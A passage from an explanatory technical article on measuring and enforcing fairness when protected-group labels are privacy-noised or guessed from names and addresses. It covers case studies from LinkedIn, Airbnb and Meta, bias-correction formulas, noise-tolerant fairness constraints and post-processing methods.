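In production, LinkedIn tested one system that ranks members and another that recommends items to them, and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. LinkedIn flags a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that members whose race is hard to infer from their surname and area pull measured gaps towards zero, so a moderate disparity could go unnoticed.

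Airbnb uses a different kind of protection. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes Project Lighthouse, which compares how often hosts accept guests they are likely to perceive as white or Black. An outside partner judges each guest's perceived race from a photo and first name. Airbnb removes booking records or makes them less detailed until each remaining one is identical to at least k − 1 others, a standard called k-anonymity. If everyone in such a set has the same perceived race, the system changes one person's recorded race at random, so that knowing someone is in the set doesn't reveal their perceived race for certain.

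The chance of a false label therefore depends on the guest's booking record, which breaks the formula's assumption. This should matter little in practice, because in most of Airbnb's simulations with k of 5 or more, under 1% of records were in sets with a single race. Blurring the booking records probably causes more error.

Basu and colleagues simulated 400,000 booking requests and a product change that narrowed the acceptance gap by one percentage point. The last column below shows how often a test would wrongly indicate that the change had widened the gap, estimated from their averages and standard deviations.

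| k | Average measured narrowing | Standard deviation | Chance of the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no anonymisation) | 0.99 points | 0.49 | 2% |
| 5 | 0.97 points | 0.50 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.89 points | 0.64 | 8% |

They judged k = 5 suitable for measuring the effect of product features. *Measuring Data Quality for Project Lighthouse* (Bloomston, Burke and colleagues, 2025) reports that Airbnb has since replaced these custom simulations with general checks of how closely the anonymised columns match the originals. The checks don't use race data, which helps protect privacy, but they can't show how the changed race labels affect a gap.

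Meta's system does more than measure a gap. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares the people who see an ad with the eligible audience, by gender and estimated race. According to Osoba and colleagues, Meta also estimates race with BISG, but adds privacy noise to the totals instead of each person's label.

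Adding noise to group totals is much less likely to reverse the measured gap than adding noise to each person's label. In the earlier example with 1,000 people and ε = 0.5, suppose a trusted curator with the true labels added standard Laplace noise to the numbers of accepted and rejected people in each group. The chance of a wrong sign would rise from 6% to about 7%, compared with 35% under randomised response.

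A wrong sign could have direct consequences at Meta because the system acts on its measurements. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) explains that a trained module uses the latest privacy-protected measurement to raise or lower the bid for showing an ad to a particular user. If the wrong group appeared underserved, the module could widen the gap until a later measurement corrected the error. This risk should be greatest for ads that few people have seen.

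### Group labels guessed from names and addresses

Unlike randomised response, guessing group membership from names and addresses can produce errors that depend on the decision. A neighborhood that helps predict race may also predict income, and therefore who gets a loan.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with two neighborhoods of 100 people each. The high-income one has 70 members of group a and 30 of group b, and the low-income one has the reverse. An auditor assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighborhood, so 30% of the labels are wrong. The next table compares these guesses with randomised response at the same error rate. The first two rows are examples from the paper, and the third is a variation on the second.

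| Loan approvals | True gap, a minus b | Gap with guessed labels | Average gap with randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with high income, nobody else | +0.40 | +1.00 | +0.16 |
| High income: 70% of a, 80% of b. Low income: 20% of a, 30% of b | +0.10 | +0.46 | +0.04 |
| High income: 60% of a, 90% of b. Low income: 20% of a, 50% of b | −0.14 | +0.28 | −0.06 |

In the third row, the guessed labels reverse the measured gap no matter how many people the auditor studies. The lender favors group b in both neighborhoods, but the guessed labels can only show that the high-income neighborhood does better.

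Counting each person fractionally by their probability of belonging to each group, as LinkedIn does, gives a gap of +0.11 in this example, which is smaller but still in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the fractional method is accurate in large samples if the decision is independent of race among people with the same proxy values. In the third row, the lender's preference for group b within each neighborhood violates that condition.

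The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has used BISG in fair-lending cases, including one that ended in a $98 million fine against an auto lender. Chen and colleagues tested a simpler guess, based on location alone, on about 17 million US mortgage applications with self-reported race. Assigning each applicant to a single race generally exaggerated the gaps in approval, while fractional counting understated them. The exaggeration grew when they required more confidence before assigning a race, and the strictest setting left 63% of applicants with no assigned race. The errors were in the size of the gaps, and Chen and colleagues don't report a reversed one.

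Errors in guessed race can remain related to outcomes even after an auditor controls for other factors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* finds this in data on North Carolina voters and car insurance premiums, where the errors vary with the racial makeup and economic conditions of each postal area. The estimated disparities can therefore be too small or too large. Airbnb's preliminary research found that methods such as BISG weren't accurate enough to measure its acceptance gap precisely, which is one reason it pays people to judge photos.

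Even when guesses only shrink gaps, they can shrink some much more than others. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) compared voter turnout by race among 464,700 people in one North Carolina county, using race probabilities based on surnames. The table gives each group's turnout relative to white voters in the same precinct, in standard deviations.

| Group | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Most likely race only |
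|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |

Every gap relative to white voters keeps its sign. Assigning each person their most likely race shrinks the measured gap by about half for Black voters and by about a fifth for Hispanic and Asian voters. Using the probabilities instead gives more accurate gaps for Hispanic and Asian voters but almost erases the gap for Black voters. It also puts Asian turnout slightly below Hispanic turnout, which reverses their order by self-reported race, though the difference of 0.004 is probably too small to mean anything.

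Replacing probabilities with single labels can also make an audit look more certain than it is. In one of Kurbucz's simulations, this narrowed the confidence interval by 39%, but the interval contained the true value only 1% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

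## Training methods that account for the noise

The reversals in S3 and S5 happen because the learner treats noised labels as if they were true. A learner that is given p can avoid this mistake, and a firm that adds the noise itself knows p. With enough records, then, the reversal comes from careless training rather than from privacy itself, but strong noise can make the number of records needed very large.

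### Undoing the mixing

The mixing formula gives two equations for the two noised surpluses. Solving them for the true surpluses gives

Δ₁ = [pΔ'₁ − (1 − p)Δ'₀] / (2p − 1),

and swapping the group numbers gives Δ₀. At profile 1 of S5 with ε = 0.3, p is 0.574. The records labeled "woman" have a surplus of about 0.002 and those labeled "man" about 0.038. For women the formula gives (0.574 × 0.002 − 0.426 × 0.038)/0.149, which is −0.10, the true value. The corrected model rejects women with profile 1 again, and the acceptance gap returns from −0.48 to +0.40.

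Dividing by 2p − 1 also magnifies the random variation from relabeling. The table shows the effect on the women's recovered surplus in S5, which has 1,000 records, 640 of them at profile 1. The true surplus is −100 records.

| ε | 2p − 1 | Standard deviation, in records | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 24 | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 50 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 84 | 12% |
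| 0.1 | 0.05 | 253 | 35% |

When ε is small, halving it doubles the standard deviation, so the firm needs four times as many records for the same reliability. With 100,000 records in the same proportions, the error at ε = 0.3 nearly disappears.

The correction makes mistakes rarer, but the remaining ones can be worse. At ε = 0.3 and 1,000 records, the uncorrected model accepts profile-1 women in 57% of runs, compared with 12% for the corrected model. But the corrected model accepts women and rejects men at that profile in about 1 run in 20, compared with about 1 in 800 for the uncorrected model.

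The correction restores the firm's original model, which turns down 440 women because of their sex, so it does not make the classifier fair. A firm that regards the original gap as discrimination has no reason to settle for that model, and might even prefer the model trained without the correction.

### Insurance prices from noised labels

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* undoes the mixing as a step towards a different goal. In its scheme the insurer knows each customer's features and claims, while a third party holds the noised labels and trains the model. The paper distinguishes three prices:

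- The best-estimate price is the expected cost given a customer's features and group, so it charges people directly for their group.
- The unawareness price leaves out the group, but proxies bring part of its effect back.
- The discrimination-free price works out what the customer would cost as a member of each group, then averages these costs with the same group weights for everyone.

In the paper's simulated data, smoking adds 100 to a person's healthcare costs and being a woman adds 120, or 320 between the ages of 20 and 40. Women make up 80% of smokers and, by implication, 30% of non-smokers. At age 50, the unawareness price is therefore 160 higher for smokers than for non-smokers. Smoking itself accounts for 100 of this, and the other 60 arises because smokers are more likely to be women. Male smokers pay the extra 60 too. The discrimination-free price is 100 higher for smokers.

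Calculating that price requires the expected cost for each true group, which the third party estimates by building the inverted mixing formula into the model's training loss. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to training on the true group labels, for any loss function and any number of groups. With limited data and two groups, the paper's error bound grows with p/(2p − 1), which is 1.3 at p = 0.8, 1.75 at 0.7 and 3 at 0.6. In the simulation, the estimated prices changed little between p = 0.8 and 0.7 but were much further from the true prices at 0.6.

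The third party can estimate an unknown p if some customers' features reveal their group with certainty. Underestimating p is riskier than overestimating it. If p is 0.6 and the estimate is 0.55, the correction doubles the difference between the groups' surpluses, and the model may then reject a group it would have accepted with true labels. Underestimates were also more harmful in tests on 1,338 US health insurance records, and the paper suggests adding a small positive constant to the estimate.

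A discrimination-free price can reverse a gap by design, and can reverse it further than noise does. In the earlier linear example, full noise turned a gap of +0.10 into −0.05. The discrimination-free price averages over the groups, which removes the whole direct effect of membership, including the part a proxy would pick up. This leaves only the other feature's effect, which is a gap of −0.10.

### When a constraint on noised labels holds for the true groups

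A firm can try to reduce the gap between groups by adding a constraint to training, such as equal acceptance rates. If it has only noised group labels, it needs to know whether a model that meets the constraint for the noised groups also meets it for the true ones. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, if the model's predictions do not use the group label, exact equality holds for the noised groups if and only if it holds for the true groups. Their result covers acceptance rates, equalised odds, accuracy and precision, for any number of groups.

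As in an audit, each noised group's acceptance rate is a weighted average of the true groups' rates, so anyone who knows the weights can solve for the true rates. The calculation fails if the model uses the noised label, because men labeled "man" and men labeled "woman" can have different acceptance rates.

Suppose a model accepts 50% of men and 30% of women, the groups are equal in size and ε = 1. The true gap in acceptance rates is 0.20, but the gap measured with the noisy labels is 0.09. Another 30% of each sex share a borderline profile that the model rejects. To close the measured gap, the firm accepts a random 31% of the borderline applicants labeled "woman". The noisy groups now have equal acceptance rates, but the true gap has fallen only to 0.16, because some of the extra places went to men labeled "woman" and none went to women labeled "man".

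### Adjusting the limit

In practice, firms usually allow some gap. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, prove that a true gap of at most τ corresponds exactly to a measured gap of at most

τ · (1 − α − β),

where α is the share of people labeled 1 who belong to group 0, and β is the share labeled 0 who belong to group 1. The factor is the same one by which noise shrinks a gap in an audit. The result assumes that the firm knows or can estimate α and β, that mislabeling doesn't depend on anything except the true group, and that the model doesn't see the label when it predicts. The firm can then use any existing fair-training method with the stricter limit.

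Without this adjustment, the constraint can be useless. Suppose a firm with the S5 data and ε = 0.3 wants a true gap of at most 0.10. It should require a measured gap of at most 0.015. If it requires 0.10 instead, the model that ignores sex passes with a measured gap of −0.07, although its true gap is −0.48.

Even the right limit allows a small reversal, because it applies to the gap's absolute value. The most accurate rule for S5 that ignores sex and keeps the gap within 0.10 accepts everyone with profile 2 and 21% of those with profile 1, chosen at random. It accepts 14% of men and 24% of women, which changes the gap from +0.40 to −0.10 and still meets the firm's target.

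Lamy and colleagues tested the adjustment on COMPAS with 15% of race labels flipped, which corresponds to ε = 1.73. They measured the results on true labels and averaged them over three random splits. Training with the unadjusted limit produced a gap well above the permitted one, while the adjusted limit brought it roughly to the permitted level with a small loss of accuracy. Trying to repair individual labels before training reduced accuracy much more.

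### Estimating the true groups' rates during training

*Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (Celis, Huang and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to several groups and to measures such as precision. The method uses a known table of the probability that a member of each group receives each group label. It inverts this table to estimate the rate for each true group, then requires the lowest estimated rate to be at least a chosen fraction of the highest. With enough data, the resulting classifier very probably comes close to this target on the true groups and fits the training data at least as well as the best classifier that meets the target exactly.

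The guarantee requires every label to be correct more than half the time. Under generalised randomised response with six groups, ε must therefore be above ln 5, about 1.61. The guarantee also weakens as the labels approach chance and when few members of a group have positive predictions.

Celis and colleagues compared several methods on the Adult data, flipping 30% of women's labels and 10% of men's. The table gives averages over 50 runs. The ratio is the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates.

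| Method | Accuracy | Ratio of acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 0.31 |
| Constraint that ignores the noise | 76% | 0.68 |
| Lamy and colleagues, limit 0.10 | 78% | 0.69 |
| Lamy and colleagues, limit 0.04 | 67% | 0.85 |
| Celis and colleagues, target 0.9 | 76% | 0.85 |

The last method looks best, but its ratio varied a lot between runs. More importantly, Celis and colleagues calculated the ratios on noised test labels, so the table doesn't show how the true groups fared or which sex ended up ahead.

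*Robust Optimization for Fairness* takes a more cautious approach that needs only an upper limit on how far each noised group may differ from the true one. Its results can be overly conservative unless that limit is tight. A firm that uses randomised response knows the noise rate exactly, so it gains little from such caution.

### Correcting a finished classifier

Another approach is to keep the classifier unchanged and adjust its decisions afterward. The firm chooses four acceptance probabilities, one for each combination of group and original decision, so that both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

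Mozannar and colleagues use a two-step method. They first train a model without the group label, under a fairness constraint on the noised groups. They then adjust its decisions on a separate half of the data using each person's noised label. A firm that knows p can calculate how any such rule affects the true groups, and it chooses the rule's probabilities to equalize the groups' rates. Any remaining gap comes from sampling error and could favor either group. When the noise is strong, the label has so little influence that the rule must largely ignore the original predictions, which reduces accuracy. In ten random splits of the Adult data, the two-step method left smaller gaps than the first step alone at every ε, but was less accurate.

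Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, study a firm that chooses the four probabilities from noised labels without correcting for the noise, but applies them to people's true groups. Makhlouf and Arcolezi also use noised labels in training and true labels at decision time. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern show that the adjustment can't widen the gap between the groups' true or false positive rates if two conditions hold. Among people with the same true group and outcome, the noised label must be independent of the classifier's decision, and the rates at which the two groups are mislabeled must add up to no more than one.

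The adjustment usually corrects too little. For two groups of equal size, the remaining gap can be as large as 54% of the original at ε = 1 and 9% at ε = 3. The theorem concerns absolute gaps, but a step in its proof shows that the gap also keeps its sign, as long as the adjustment never favors people the classifier rejected over those it accepted.

If errors in the group labels depend on the classifier's decision, the adjustment can overcorrect. In a counterexample from Awasthi and colleagues, a classifier accepts 65% of qualified people in group 0 and 60% in group 1. Of the qualified people it rejects in group 0, 15% are mislabeled as group 1, and all other labels are correct. These errors make the acceptance rate for qualified people look higher than it is in group 0 and lower than it is in group 1. The adjustment then cuts group 0's actual rate to 54% and leaves group 1's at 60%. The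 gap reverses and grows from 5 points to 6, although only about 5% of the qualified people in group 0 were mislabeled.

If the classifier doesn't use the noised label, randomised response ensures that errors in the group labels don't depend on the classifier's mistakes. Guessed labels may not meet this condition. Awasthi and colleagues predicted gender from two personality scores in a survey of 1,885 people about drug use, and 40% of the predictions were wrong. For amphetamines, adjusting the classifier with these predicted labels lowered the gap between men's and women's false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065, and the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076. For cannabis, the false positive gap rose from 0.052 to 0.073. They attribute the rise to the small sample, since the gap also grew when they used true labels. When they altered labels in the Adult dataset only for people the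 classifier had misjudged, the gaps grew sharply even at moderate noise.

### Practical checks

A firm should report each group's acceptance rate, or the gap with its sign, before and after adding noise. It can also set a separate limit on the gap in each direction, because the training procedure that Mozannar and colleagues use already writes the limit as two inequalities, one for each direction. For example, a firm could allow women a lead of 2 points and men a lead of 10, or the other way round.

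It is also worth training one model on the noised labels as they are, one with the mixing undone, and one without the protected attribute. Their gaps in S5 with plenty of data are as follows.

| ε | Noised labels as they are | Mixing undone | Attribute omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.48 |
| 0.3 | −0.48 | +0.40 | −0.48 |

If the first two models differ, the noise has already changed decisions. At ε = 1 it has not changed them, but the third model indicates that stronger noise would reverse the gap between the groups. The third model can be trained without group labels, and with enough data, noised labels are sufficient to audit it.

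The most useful addition is a small sample of people whose true group the firm knows. With two equal groups and ε = 0.3, one true label gives about as much information about a gap as 45 noised ones. A sample of 25 men and 25 women would be enough to detect a reversal as large as the one in S5, since the gap of −0.48 would be more than four times its standard error. Smaller gaps need many more people. The firm can also use the sample to check whether false labels are more common among people the model rejects, the pattern that caused the overcorrection in the counterexample.

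The sample shouldn't simply be whoever volunteers. Mozannar and colleagues show that volunteers give an accurate acceptance gap if, within each group, the choice to reveal membership is unrelated to the model's decision. If successful women are more willing than other women to state their sex, the sample will overstate women's acceptance rate. When the sample is fairly large, the firm can also use it in training, applying the fairness constraint only to people with true labels and using everyone's data to learn to predict the outcome. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) implemented this proposal but found that its guarantee depends on a quantity the method gives no way to estimate. The firm should therefore keep some true labels out of training and use them to check the final gap.
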